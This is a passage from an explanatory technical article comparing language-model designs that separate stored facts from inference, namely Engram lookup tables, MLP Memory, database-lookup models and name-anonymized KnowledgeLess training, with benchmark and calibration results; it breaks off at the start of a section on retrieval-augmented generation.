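Labels with only two values also lose information, because a claim that is 45% likely to be true and one that is 99% likely can both be labelled "reliable". *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) describes a related method, CURE, in which the model gives every claim a confidence between 0 and 1. Training first teaches the model this format, then teaches it to match its confidence to how often its claims are correct, and then improves the factual accuracy of its answers. A developer can then choose the confidence threshold for keeping a claim when the model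 answers, without retraining it. The threshold could be 95% for an engineer and 60% for a student writing a first draft.

### The bridge forecast under both designs

The memory and reason tokens would keep the whole bridge trace and mark the forecast about the cables as an inference. Calibration-Aware Generation might remove the forecast. No document states that the bridge will need new cables before 2040, so the search would leave the claim unsupported, or the checker would class it as having nothing to verify. The rewriting rules don't allow an answer to base a factual claim on a step with either label. A model trained this way could learn to leave out well-founded predictions because nobody has published them, while a misprint repeated on several websites could pass as reliable. The main benchmarks test established facts, so they would hardly reveal this problem.

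A model that wrote both kinds of label would still handle the forecast incorrectly. Suppose the opening year is only 60% likely to be right. That is above the threshold of 0.4, so the model would probably mark the year as reliable and treat it as certain. It would then put the forecast at 80% instead of 60%, the same overconfidence that results when a knowledge module passes on its facts as plain text. With a threshold of 0.7, the model would leave the year out and lose its best evidence.

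## Lookup memory inside the network: Engram and MLP Memory

Labels and confidence scores leave a model's facts and reasoning in the same weights. Engram, a design from DeepSeek and Peking University, gives the network a separate lookup table. Cheng, Tian and colleagues presented it in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (January 2026) as a way to make models more efficient, not as a way to reduce confident errors.

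An ordinary model has no lookup step, so it has to compute what even a familiar name refers to. In an example Cheng and colleagues take from earlier research, a model needs about six layers to recognize "Diana, Princess of Wales". The first two layers represent only the country of Wales, the fourth represents a royal title, and the sixth represents Diana herself. A lookup table could supply the result in one step and free those layers for other work.

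### From recent tokens to stored vectors

Suppose a user asks when the Victoria Bridge opened, and each word is one token. When the model reaches "Bridge", Engram works as follows.

1. It converts each token to a standard form, so that "Bridge" and "bridge" count as the same token.
2. It takes the last two tokens, "victoria bridge", and the last three, "the victoria bridge".
3. It applies a hash function to each sequence, a fixed piece of arithmetic that turns any sequence into a row number. It does this eight times per sequence, with a different function and a different table each time.
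4. It reads the vector, or list of numbers, in each of the 16 rows and joins them into one long vector $e$.

Hashing is necessary because no table could have a row for every phrase. A later DeepSeek model has 99,092 standard tokens, which can form about 9.8 billion pairs, but each of its tables has only about 16 million rows. More than 600 possible pairs therefore share each row, though most of these pairs never occur in real text. *A Collision-Free Hot-Tier Extension for Engram-Style Conditional Memory* (2026) describes how such collisions make phrases with different meanings share a vector. Using eight tables reduces this problem, since two phrases that share a row in one table will almost certainly have different rows in the others.

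The choice of rows depends only on the tokens, so the computer can fetch the vectors in advance from cheap memory outside the graphics processor. In a test with a 100-billion-parameter table, fetching them this way slowed the model by less than 3%.

The rows hold numbers that training adjusts along with the rest of the network, and people cannot read them as facts such as "The bridge opened in 1962". Every town's Victoria Bridge uses the same 16 rows. The later layers still have to work out which bridge the user means and produce a year, so some recall remains outside the table.

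In their survey *Memory for Large Language Models*, Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) class Engram as explicit memory because it has its own lookup procedure. They also class it as memory that changes only during training, and list rigidity among the main risks of this type. Unlike a MYCIN maintainer, an engineer who found a wrong opening year in Engram would have no single entry to correct, and changing a row could affect other phrases that use it.

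### How the gate works

The retrieved vector may be irrelevant, because of a collision or because a phrase has several meanings. Engram therefore computes a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that scales the vector before it enters the network. Two learned matrices first convert $e$ into a key $k$, which Engram uses for matching, and a value $v$, which is the content to add:

$$k = W_K e, \qquad v = W_V e$$

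The gate $\alpha$ compares the key with $h$, the network's current vector at that position, which reflects the text so far:

$$\alpha = \sigma\left(\frac{\mathrm{norm}(h)\cdot \mathrm{norm}(k)}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the length of the vectors, "norm" rescales each vector to a standard size, and $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. In words, the gate is large when the key points in a similar direction to the current context. The network then adds $\alpha v$ to its running computation. (The original version also passes the result through a small filter over neighbouring tokens.)

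Apart from some learned scaling factors, the formula reduces to $\sigma(\sqrt{d}\cos\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors. In the main Engram model, $d$ is 2,560, so a cosine of 0.05 gives a gate of 0.93 and a cosine of −0.05 gives 0.07. Perpendicular vectors give 0.5, which means that the key and the context are unrelated and should not be read as a 50% probability that a claim is true.

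The model performs this lookup at layers 2 and 15, with four gates at each. In a smaller test model, removing the gate was one of the three changes that most worsened predictions. An early lookup saves the most work, but the network must then set the gate after processing little context.

### Equal size and equal compute

Cheng and colleagues compared Engram with a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many small subnetworks, called experts, but uses only a few of them for each token, so most of the parameters are idle at any moment. Engram allocates some of this spare capacity to its lookup table.

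They trained two models on the same 262 billion tokens. Both had 26.7 billion parameters, of which 3.8 billion were active for each token. One had 72 selectable experts per layer, while the other had 55 and put the 5.7 billion parameters this saved into a lookup table.

| Benchmark | Main subject | Experts only | With Engram | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in many fields | 57.4 | 60.4 | +3.0 |
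| CMMLU | Similar questions in Chinese | 57.9 | 61.9 | +4.0 |
| TriviaQA | Trivia | 48.8 | 50.7 | +1.9 |
| PopQA | Facts about people and things, many obscure | 19.2 | 19.4 | +0.2 |
| BBH | Varied reasoning problems | 50.9 | 55.9 | +5.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | School science | 70.1 | 73.8 | +3.7 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 28.3 | 30.7 | +2.4 |
| CCPM | Matching lines of Chinese poetry | 79.6 | 87.1 | +7.5 |

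The paper's abstract gives the MMLU gain as 3.4 points, but its results table gives 3.0. The 3.4-point gain is on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the test.

Separate experiments with models of about 6 and 10 billion parameters varied how much of the spare capacity went to the table. Predictions were best when the table got roughly 20–25%. In the larger model, the average loss per token fell from 1.7248 with experts only to 1.7109 near the best split, which means the model gave the correct next token about 1.4% more probability on average. Performance got worse again when the table was too large, because the model had too few experts left to process what it retrieved.

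### Why reasoning improved

Cheng and colleagues emphasize that reasoning gained even more than knowledge. This is true of BBH, but MATH gained less than MMLU. The clearest result is that the table helped little with plain recall. PopQA hardly changed, and TriviaQA rose by under two points. One likely reason is that experts can store facts too, so the table partly replaced storage the comparison model already had. A larger table of 18.5 billion parameters, added without removing more experts, raised PopQA to 21.2 and TriviaQA to 51.8.

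The Engram paper attributes the gains in reasoning to the table doing some of the early layers' work, which leaves more layers for everything else. When the researchers converted each layer's activity into a prediction of the next token, the early layers came closer to the final prediction in the Engram model than in the model without it. Activity in layer 5 with Engram also most resembled activity in about layer 12 without it.

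The second comparison used the last token of named entities, where a phrase table should help most. It is good evidence that the model recognizes names earlier, but it doesn't show that the model has seven more layers to use on a logic puzzle.

The table may also free the attention heads from piecing together common phrases, which could help the model use distant parts of a text. On a test of finding all of several items hidden in a long document, Engram scored 97.0% and the comparison model 84.2%, even when the two were equally good at predicting ordinary text before their training on long documents.

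### Switching the memory off

Cheng and colleagues found the most direct evidence of a division of labour when they suppressed the table's output in a trained model and left everything else unchanged. The model kept only 29–44% of its original performance on factual questions, with TriviaQA the lowest, but 81–93% on reading comprehension, where the answer is in a supplied text.

This division is much sharper than the one Merullo and colleagues found in an ordinary model, which kept 74–86% of its performance on questions answered from memory after they edited its weights. Building a separate store into the network before training evidently moves more of the recall into it.

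But the test exaggerates how much the model gains from having a table. Without its table, the Engram model keeps 29% of its TriviaQA score of 50.7, or about 15, while the comparison model, which never had a table, scored 48.8. The Engram model had learned to rely on its table, so removing it took away facts that the model would otherwise have stored elsewhere. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that because the model never trained without its memory, results could be distorted on tasks that mix several abilities. They therefore concentrate on factual questions and reading comprehension, so the test doesn't establish how much reasoning depends on the table.

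The test also can't show exactly what the table contributes, because two different failures would both produce a wrong answer. Without the rows for "Victoria Bridge", the model might lose the opening year, or it might fail to recognize the bridge and so be unable to recall a year still stored in its other weights.

### Released models

DeepSeek has since released a model that uses Engram. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026), describes a main network of 552 billion parameters and another 196 billion in Engram tables. This version of Engram also looks up sequences of four tokens and leaves out the filter over neighbouring tokens. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, from Alibaba's Qwen team, has a similar memory under another name.

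In *Let the Gate Decide*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) set every row of both models' tables to zero and measured the effect on accuracy.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek, with table | DeepSeek, table zeroed | Share kept, DeepSeek | Share kept, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 52.4% | 15.6% | 30% | 67% |
| NQ-open (questions from web searches) | 32.7% | 23.4% | 71% | 84% |
| TriviaQA | 82.8% | 68.4% | 83% | 87% |
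| CMMLU | 89.5% | 81.4% | 91% | 95% |

DeepSeek's released model kept 83% of its TriviaQA score without the table, compared with 29% for the research model. Its main network is about 25 times as large and was trained on far more text, so it probably stores many well-known facts itself. Knowledge is sharply divided between the table and the network only for the less familiar facts in PopQA. Developers therefore can't rely on this design to store every fact in the table, where its source would be clear.

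Chen and colleagues add that without the table, the answers "stay well formed, but the facts are wrong". The model kept answering instead of declining, so a model can lose most of a separate memory without any obvious change in how it writes. This doesn't show how the model would behave in conversation, because their PopQA prompts included 15 worked examples, which encourage a model to answer in the same way.

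*Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on two models in the Metis-1.6 series, describes a table of the same kind that the developers removed before release. Its gates had almost closed by the end of training, with none above 0.0141. The report suggests that the early layers already combined neighbouring tokens, and that collisions made the lookups too noisy to be worth using.

### Why the gate is not a confidence

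The gate's value, a number between 0 and 1, measures how well a retrieved vector fits the context, not how likely the memory is to be correct. In the examples that Cheng and colleagues print, the gate opens at the end of "Alexander the Great", "the Milky Way" and "By the way", though the last phrase makes no claim.

If the training texts all repeated a misprint giving 1926 as the year the Victoria Bridge opened, the table could help the model recall that wrong year. When a user asks about the bridge, the retrieved vector fits the question, so the gate can open wide and the model can answer 1926. The gate may stay nearly shut when the user mentions the bridge only as a place to meet a friend, even if everything in memory about the bridge is correct.

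Measurements on DeepSeek's released model support this reading. Chen and colleagues found that the same stored row for "a good" had a combined gate strength 57 times as high in "key to a good holiday" as in "there is a good and clear reason". In the question "Who is the author of *The Pianoplayers*?", one gate was 0.035 at "The" and 0.20–0.26 at the three tokens of "Pianoplayers". Gates tended to be larger for rarer phrases. If a developer read them as confidence, the model would often appear most certain about obscure names, where its facts are least reliable.

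Their compression experiments are more informative. They reduced each number in the table to about one bit, which damages the stored content, then used the damaged table for the gates, the values or both.

| Where the model used the damaged table | Change in PopQA accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gates only | +0.08 points |
| Values only | −4.03 points |
| Both | −3.87 points |

The loss of 3.87 points is about 550 fewer right answers out of 14,267. In the *Pianoplayers* question, the model named Ellen Gilchrist instead of Anthony Burgess. Yet on ordinary text, the gates computed from the damaged table matched the original ones almost exactly, with a correlation of at least 0.989. A useful confidence score should fall when the stored facts become less reliable, but the gates hardly changed. Chen and colleagues were studying how to save memory, so this conclusion about confidence is an inference from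 their results. The gate may still carry some information about errors, as a signal for familiar names does in ordinary models. Testing this would require comparing gate values on right and wrong answers.

Even if the gate $\alpha$ measured reliability, later layers would receive only the product $\alpha v$, not the gate itself. A gate of 0.2 on a value of 10 and a gate of 0.5 on a value of 4 both add 2. The network adds this product to everything else it has computed at that position, without marking that it came from the table. Engram therefore doesn't pass on a fact's source or probability, and an inference based on the fact can still be overconfident.

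Cheng and colleagues report accuracy, speed and the loss on predicted text, but they don't measure calibration or hallucination. The loss is lower when the model assigns better probabilities to the next token, but those probabilities mix uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about wording. Their results therefore can't show whether a model with Engram makes fewer confident errors than one without it.

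### A memory that imitates a search

*MLP Memory* (Wei, Cao and colleagues, 2025) stores knowledge in a second, separately trained network, which learns to imitate an older method that searches a large collection of text. For every position in the collection, the older method saves the language model's internal vector and the next token. When the model generates text, the method finds the saved vectors closest to the current one and predicts the tokens that followed them. The search is slow, and the saved data for 5 billion tokens take up about 40 terabytes.

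Wei and colleagues ran this search on training text and taught a simple network, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), to produce the same predictions directly. It has 1 billion parameters and takes up about 4 gigabytes. The language model itself doesn't change. At each step, the system mixes the two predictions:

$$p(w) = \lambda\,p_{\text{memory}}(w) + (1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{model}}(w)$$

If the memory gives "1962" a probability of 0.7, the model gives it 0.3, and $\lambda$ is 0.5, the combined probability is 0.5. The formula resembles the correct way to combine the cases in which a fact is right or wrong, but $\lambda$ is the same for every question in a task. The memory would therefore have just as much influence if it gave 0.7 to the misprint "1926" instead. Engram's gate at least changes with the context.

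Setting the mixing weight to 0 restores the original model exactly, which is a practical advantage. But the original model still contains all its own facts, so MLP Memory adds a second store of knowledge without removing the first.

Adding the memory to Mistral-7B, an open model, raised its average score on five question-answering benchmarks from 32.1 to 36.1. Wei and colleagues also report that the memory reduced hallucinations by up to 10 points on HaluEval, which tests whether a model can identify factual inconsistencies in a piece of text. The scores below are the percentages of correct judgments.

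| Type of text | Mistral-7B | With retrieved documents | With MLP Memory | Gain from MLP Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | 57.18 | 59.06 | 66.86 | +9.68 |
| Answers to questions | 53.99 | 65.09 | 64.07 | +10.08 |
| Summaries | 50.27 | not tested | 52.41 | +2.14 |

The memory made the model better at detecting errors, but a model can improve at this without making fewer errors in its own answers. Davidson and colleagues found that models could often judge a fact before they could state it. If half of the test items contain an error, guessing would score 50%, so the original model was barely better than chance. The model with the memory still misjudged about a third of the dialogues and answers. For judging answers to questions, retrieved documents helped slightly more than the memory did.

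Two details make the exact gains uncertain. An appendix to the paper swaps the best scores for dialogue and question answering, which would make the gains 6.89 and 12.87 points. The reported scores also match those for the best of 12 mixing weights in that appendix. If Wei and colleagues chose the weights using the same items they reported scores on, the results are somewhat inflated.

HaluEval accuracy also doesn't measure calibration. The memory tends to concentrate its probability on fewer tokens than a language model does. It took an average of 13 of the memory's most likely tokens to reach a total probability of 80%, compared with 23 of the language model's. This could make the combined system more confident in right answers, but also in wrong ones when the memory has learned a misprint.

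## Language models trained to store fewer facts

Engram and MLP Memory give a network an extra store of facts, but the rest of the network can still memorize the same facts from its training text. Two other designs change the training text so that the network memorizes less. Limited Memory Language Models learn to look up facts in a database that people can read and edit. KnowledgeLess Language Models learn from text in which placeholders replace names, so they have little chance to connect a fact with the person or thing it concerns.

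### Learning to look up a value

In *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2026), Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues at Cornell University store each fact in a database as an entity, a relation and a value, such as (Victoria Bridge, opening year) → 1962. They built the database from the model's training text, about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia.

1. GPT-4o inserted lookups into a small set of sample passages, wherever a sentence stated a fact about an entity.
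2. A smaller model, after deliberately brief training on these lookups, measured how predictable each one was. The researchers discarded the least predictable 10%. GPT-4o reads a whole passage at once, so it sometimes wrote lookups that a model working from left to right could not have known to make.
3. Another small model learned from the remaining lookups and annotated the rest of Wikipedia.

This produced 54.6 million facts. In the training text, a sentence about the bridge would now read:

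> The Victoria Bridge opened in [look up: Victoria Bridge, opening year → 1962] 1962.

The year appears twice, once as the value from the database and once in the original sentence. Ordinary training would adjust the weights to predict both. Zhao and colleagues leave the database's value out of the training loss:

$$L = -\sum_t m_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1 \dots x_{t-1})$$

Here $m_t$ is 0 for the tokens of the returned value and for the marker that closes the lookup, and 1 for all other tokens. If the loss included the returned value, training would reward the model for predicting "1962" from "Victoria Bridge, opening year", which means memorizing the fact. The second "1962" stays in the loss, but the model can predict it by copying the year it has just received. So the model learns when to make a lookup, what to look up and how to use the result, but training does little to make it memorize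 the year.

### Failed lookups

When the trained model writes a lookup, the system compares it with the stored facts by converting each phrase into a vector that reflects its meaning. This lets "Victoria Bridge, year opened" match the entry for "opening year" despite the different wording. The system takes the closest entry if the similarity is at least 0.6, where 1 is a perfect match. Otherwise, it inserts "unknown" and the model continues writing.

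Zhao and colleagues point out that failed lookups are detectable, whereas an ordinary model that has never learned the opening year leaves no comparable sign. But they did not train the model to respond to "unknown", leaving that for future work, so it might write that the opening year is not recorded, or it might write 1982. In one of their tests, the system dropped failed lookups and let the model answer from its weights. A developer could have the program print "I don't know" whenever a lookup fails, but the researchers did not test this.

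Some failures also go undetected. The threshold of 0.6 applies to similarity in meaning, so a query about the Victoria Bridge in one town could return the opening year of a Victoria Bridge in another. The model would receive the wrong year in the same form as a correct one.

### Factual precision in small models

The researchers trained each model twice on the same Wikipedia text, once with lookups and once without. FactScore is the percentage of claims in generated biographies that a trusted source supports. In T-REx, the model fills in the missing word in a factual statement. The PopQA questions used here are about subjects whose Wikipedia pages are rarely visited.

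| Model | FactScore | T-REx | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 176 million parameters, ordinary | 10.1 | 46.3 | 24.6 |
| 176 million parameters, with lookups | 30.6 | 54.1 | 49.6 |
| 382 million parameters, ordinary | 14.0 | 52.0 | 22.7 |
| 382 million parameters, with lookups | 31.9 | 58.1 | 50.8 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters, ordinary | 34.0 | 60.5 | 29.2 |

With a database, the 382-million-parameter model came close to Llama 2, which is about 18 times as large, on two tests and far surpassed it on obscure subjects. This comparison is loose because Llama 2 trained on a much wider range of text. Ordinary models of the same size are a fairer comparison, and the models with database lookups outscored them on every test except general language understanding, where scores were about the same.

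Even so, about two thirds of the claims in the biographies had no support. The first version of the paper, *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2025), also gives the number of claims in each biography. By those figures, lookups reduced the 382-million-parameter model's unsupported claims from roughly 27 to 23 per biography and increased its supported claims from about 5 to 11. That version also reports a stricter T-REx measure, which counts only the first word the model writes. The model scored 34.6% on it with lookups and 34.5% without.

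The researchers also intervened to make the models consult the database. For the biographies, they added 5 to the score of the token that opens a lookup at every step, which multiplies its odds against ordinary words by about 148. On T-REx, they forced a lookup at the missing word. Without these interventions, a model might make fewer lookups and state more facts from its weights.

### Facts left in the weights

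Disconnecting the database shows how much knowledge remains in the weights. Without it, the 382-million-parameter model scored 38.5% on T-REx, nearly three quarters of the ordinary model's 52.0%. Some correct answers need little knowledge, such as "actor" in a sentence about a film star. But the annotator may also have missed many facts, and the model learns any fact that appears in its training text without a lookup. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the weights retain some knowledge.

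Storing facts in a database makes them easier to delete. TOFU is a benchmark with 4,000 questions about 200 fictional authors. After the database entries behind 5% of the questions were deleted, a statistical test could not distinguish the model from one that had never learned those facts, and its performance on other subjects did not suffer. The best rival method, which retrains the weights to suppress the facts, made the model worse in general.

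MYCIN's maintainers could also remove a rule without changing the inference engine, and the result shows that a language model can work in a similar way. But TOFU is an easy case because its facts are about fictional authors, whom the model had not learned about from ordinary text, and because GPT-4o had annotated the whole dataset. If an engineer deleted the opening year of a real bridge, the model might still have learned it from a sentence that the annotator missed. Deletion also doesn't teach the model to abstain. The next query about the bridge might return "unknown" or the opening year of a bridge with a similar name.

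### Lookups as evidence of recall

A program that records the lookups could use them to label the claims in an answer. The experiments did not include this, but the record would support the following labels.

| What the record contains | Label | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A lookup found an entry, and the sentence repeats its value | Recalled from the database | The entry is false, or concerns another bridge |
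| A lookup found nothing | No stored support | The model guessed a year |
| No lookup | No database source | The model inferred the claim, or recalled it from its weights |

"The bridge opened in 1962" would get the first label, and "It will probably need new cables before 2040" would get the last. The first label is better evidence than Jin and colleagues' memory token, because here the year comes from outside the network. The last label is weaker evidence, because it would identify inferences reliably only if the weights held no facts, and the T-REx result shows that they hold many.

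The original database also doesn't record where a fact came from. Its successor, *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), links every stored value to its source document, so a program could show the user the page that 1962 came from. When the model reaches a fact, it produces a special marker instead of writing a query in words, and the system searches for the entry closest to the network's internal vector at that point. This removes the need to express every fact as an entity and a relation, and the database built from Wikipedia grew to about 240 million entries.

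Feldman and colleagues report that a model with 360 million parameters roughly matched GPT-4o mini and beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of short factual questions. This comparison measures whether a system can find facts, but not whether it can tell when it has failed to find one. The basic procedure inserts the entry closest to the query. Unless a developer adds a minimum similarity, a query about a bridge that has no entry would return a fact about something else instead of "unknown".

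Neither Cornell design attaches a probability to a stored fact, so a forecast based on a doubtful entry will still be overconfident. The database could hold a reliability score for each entry, but the model would need training to use it. The experiments on the first version test accuracy, text prediction and deletion, but not calibration.

### Training on text without names

Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, did measure calibration. Their method needs no database during training. A program finds the names in each document and replaces them with placeholders that give only the type of entity and an arbitrary identifier. "The Victoria Bridge in Brisbane opened in 1962" might become:

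> FACILITY27 in GPE61 opened in 1962.

"GPE" is the label for countries, cities and states. The program uses the same placeholder for every occurrence of a name within a document, so the model can still follow who did what. But the same placeholder can stand for a different name in another document. The model can therefore learn that bridges open in particular years, and which years are common, without learning when the Victoria Bridge opened.

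A model trained this way also works on anonymized text. When a user asks about the bridge, the system replaces the names in the question and in any supporting passage, runs the model, and puts the real names back into its answer.

Some facts remain after the program replaces names. Cohen and colleagues estimate from a check of 50 documents that it misses about 13% of names, and a phrase such as "the 44th President" can identify someone without a name. The replacement can also hide information the model needs. The program generally gives "Barack Obama" and "President Obama" different placeholders because it doesn't detect that both names refer to the same person. Similarly, if a question uses another name for "the Victoria Suspension Bridge", a passage about the bridge might appear to concern a different one.

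In an odder example from the paper, the question "Would a microwave heat up a brick faster than a glass of water?" became a question about "PRODUCT195", and the model answered "no" with 61% confidence. The paper presents this as a success compared with an ordinary model's "yes" at 69%, but the model could not have known that the product was a microwave.

### Matched models with and without names

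For each comparison, Cohen and colleagues trained two models from scratch, one on the original text and one on the anonymized version. Both models had the same design, settings and amount of text. The researchers tested five designs, with 135 million to 3 billion parameters, on 2.5 billion tokens. They trained only the 1.7-billion-parameter design on 10 and 20 billion tokens as well. The results below are for that design at 20 billion tokens.

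| Test | Ordinary model | KnowledgeLess model |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA (missing facts), no supporting text | 33.8% | 3.7% |
| SQuAD (questions on Wikipedia), no supporting text | 27.5% | 1.9% |
| LAMA, with supporting text | 38.9% | 45.6% |
| SQuAD, with supporting text | 49.8% | 56.7% |
| Natural Questions, with supporting text | 25.9% | 30.6% |
| FEVER (checking claims against evidence), F1 score | 86.0 | 95.1 |

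The KnowledgeLess model could recall almost nothing, yet it was better at using a supplied text. This separates recall from the use of supplied text far more sharply than the Limited Memory models did. Anonymization also left general language skills intact. One KnowledgeLess model averaged 65.8 on the SuperGLUE tests, compared with 64.4 for its ordinary counterpart.

The drop in recall may partly reflect how the test works. If the system turns "When did the Victoria Bridge open?" into "When did FACILITY27 open?", no model could answer from memory. One table lists a closed-book score of 2.9% for a KnowledgeLess model that received real names. This matches the score with placeholders, but the paper doesn't describe the test, so the number may have been carried over. A separate experiment gives firmer evidence that the KnowledgeLess model stores fewer facts. Simple classifiers could identify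 an entity from the ordinary model's internal activity 78.4% of the time, compared with 52.1% for the KnowledgeLess model.

Confidence improved as well. The results below are for questions with supporting text, with the ordinary model first in each pair.

| Training text | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 billion tokens | 0.128 → 0.091 | 0.214 → 0.187 | 0.742 → 0.781 |
| 10 billion tokens | 0.115 → 0.083 | 0.205 → 0.179 | 0.756 → 0.795 |
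| 20 billion tokens | 0.104 → 0.076 | 0.198 → 0.171 | 0.768 → 0.806 |

All the measures improved at every scale. The higher AUROC is especially useful evidence, because a general lowering of confidence could not have produced it. The absolute reduction in ECE shrank from 0.037 to 0.028 as the training text grew, but anonymization removed 27–29% of the error at each scale.

### Declined questions and unsupported answers

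Cohen and colleagues also trained the models to abstain. They fine-tuned each model on some of the training questions, had it answer the rest, replaced its wrong answers with "I don't know the answer", and trained it again. After this, KnowledgeLess models got 73.6% of the answers they gave on LAMA right, averaged over the five designs, compared with 52.7% for ordinary models.

The paper's text gives average F1 scores of 29.0 and 23.2, but its table gives 34.1 and 28.0, which match the individual results. The advantage is about 6 points either way. F1 combines the accuracy of the answers given with recall, which usually means the share of all questions answered correctly. If the table uses recall in that sense, the averages imply the following for every 100 questions.

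| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary models | 20 | 18 | 62 |
| KnowledgeLess models | 23 | 8 | 69 |

The KnowledgeLess models more than halved their wrong answers and still got slightly more questions right. This is the paper's most direct evidence that confident errors fell.

In another test, the models, trained on 10 billion tokens, could decide whether to search Wikipedia. The paper counts answers without support as follows.

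| Questions | Model | Score | Searched | Unsupported answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Ordinary | 38.2 | 41% | 21.5 |
| Natural Questions | KnowledgeLess | 44.9 | 56% | 13.2 |
| TriviaQA | Ordinary | 55.8 | 38% | 18.7 |
| TriviaQA | KnowledgeLess | 61.7 | 49% | 11.4 |
| FEVER | Ordinary | 80.6 | 34% | 14.9 |
| FEVER | KnowledgeLess | 84.8 | 47% | 8.6 |

Unsupported answers fell by about 40% on each set, and the KnowledgeLess models searched more often, as models without stored facts should. But the TriviaQA results seem to conflict with the closed-book tests, in which similar models recalled only 1–2% of facts. On TriviaQA, the model searched for only 49% of the questions and scored 61.7. If that score is the percentage of all questions answered correctly, the model answered at least 12.7% of them correctly without searching. The score may exclude questions the model declined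 to answer, which would resolve the conflict, but the paper doesn't say so.

According to the paper, the relative gains were 20–25% when every model instead received the five best-matching Wikipedia passages. At 10 billion tokens, that is roughly right for Natural Questions (35.7 to 44.9) and TriviaQA (52.8 to 63.4), but the FEVER score rose only about 6%, from 79.6 to 84.2. The KnowledgeLess models also declined more questions on all three sets, by 7 or 8 percentage points.

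In one FEVER example, the models received the claim that Taylor Swift wrote a song about artificial intelligence, with no evidence for or against it. The ordinary model answered "false", while the KnowledgeLess model answered that there was not enough information, which is the intended behaviour.

### Whether missing facts caused the improvement

The natural explanation is that a model with no facts to recall must rely on the evidence it is given. Some of the ablations support this. When Cohen and colleagues replaced a larger share of the names, recall fell and the use of supporting text improved. The scores below are averages for the design with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 2.5 billion tokens.

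| Training | Questions with supporting text | Questions from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 43.1 | 34.1 |
| Half of detected names replaced | 44.5 | 20.9 |
| Three quarters replaced | 47.3 | 9.0 |
| All replaced | 48.1 | 2.9 |
| Original text first, then anonymized text | 46.8 | 28.5 |

The model in the last row, by contrast, first learned from ordinary text and then continued training on anonymized text. It kept more than four fifths of its recall and still got about three quarters of the improvement on questions with supporting text, so a model doesn't have to lose its facts to benefit. Practice at following placeholders through a passage may teach it to read more carefully, whether or not its weights also hold facts. If so, developers could get much of the gain by training an existing model further, which would be far cheaper than starting again. The paper doesn't report calibration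 for this model, so it is unclear whether the same applies to confidence.

Other kinds of damage to the training text helped much less. The results below are labelled as coming from models trained on 10 billion tokens.

| Change to the training text | Natural Questions, with retrieved passages | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7 | 0.115 |
| Random words masked | 36.9 | 0.109 |
| Whole spans removed for the model to restore | 37.5 | 0.107 |
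| Names swapped for random names of the same type | 38.1 | 0.104 |
| Names replaced by placeholders | 44.9 | 0.083 |

These results make it unlikely that noise in the training text explains the improvement. Swapping names also tests whether the loss of facts explains it, because a model that reads that the Tower Bridge opened in 1962, and elsewhere that it opened in 1890, can't learn the facts about it either. Swapping reduced ECE by 0.011, only about a third of the reduction from placeholders. If the loss of facts were the main cause, the two reductions should have been closer. However, the paper doesn't make clear whether a swapped name stayed the same throughout a document, which weakens the comparison. If every mention got a new name, the documents would have become incoherent, and the model would have had more trouble learning to follow any text.

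### How far the calibration results reach

The placeholders may also have made confidence easier to measure. Cohen and colleagues use the probability of an answer's first token as the model's confidence. A placeholder such as PERSON442 is a single token, so its probability covers the entire answer. An ordinary model might write "Leonardo DiCaprio" in several tokens, and the probability of the first would leave out any uncertainty about the rest. That probability could also be low because the model might have begun with "DiCaprio" instead. Some of the difference in ECE could therefore come from the format of the answers. This problem doesn't affect yes-or-no questions or the abstention results.

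An obvious check would be to measure the KnowledgeLess models' calibration on text with real names, but the paper tests only their accuracy on such text. Their FEVER score fell from 93.8 to 89.6, while their average on three commonsense tests hardly changed, from 70.7 to 70.3. The 4.2-point drop on FEVER is considerable because the models' advantage there was between 6.5 and 9.8 points in the main comparison. Part of that advantage evidently depends on anonymizing the question and the evidence as well as the training text.

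Each model was also fine-tuned separately on each benchmark's own training questions. Damani and colleagues found that calibration learned on one set of questions became much worse on unfamiliar subjects, and a public chat model has to answer questions of every kind. None of the matched models was trained on more than 20 billion tokens. Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the effect would persist with training on trillions of tokens, where many more facts appear often enough for an ordinary model to learn them.

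Some of the paper's numbers are also inconsistent. The FEVER scores in the comparison with other kinds of damage are labelled as coming from models trained on 10 billion tokens, but they match those of the models trained on 2.5 billion. The averages for questions with supporting text are given as 43.1 and 48.1 but should be 50.6 and 55.6 according to the main results, though the gain is 5 points either way. None of these discrepancies reverses a finding, but they make an independent replication more valuable than usual.

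A model without stored facts also has one less way to detect bad evidence. Suppose a retrieved page wrongly gives 1926 as the year the Victoria Bridge opened. An ordinary model that has stored the correct year, 1962, could detect the conflict, but a KnowledgeLess model has only the page. It also can't use the publisher's identity to judge the page's reliability, because placeholders would replace the names of both the city's official website and an anonymous blog. In the closest test, which added irrelevant or misleading sentences to the evidence, the KnowledgeLess model scored 82.6 and the ordinary model scored 78.5. However, the original evidence was still present, so the model could compare it with the added sentences. Given only the incorrect page, the KnowledgeLess model would probably answer 1926 with high confidence.

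## Retrieval-augmented generation and answers from insufficient evidence

Most companies that want a language model to use outside facts search a collection of documents, add the results to the model's input and let the model answer. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). These companies don't retrain the model to store fewer facts in its weights, so RAG separates knowledge from inference only partly.

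### From a question to a cited answer

Suppose a user asks when the Victoria Bridge opened. A typical RAG system works as follows.

1. It converts the question into a vector that reflects its meaning. (Some systems search by keyword instead.)
2. It compares this vector with the vectors of stored passages and retrieves the closest few.
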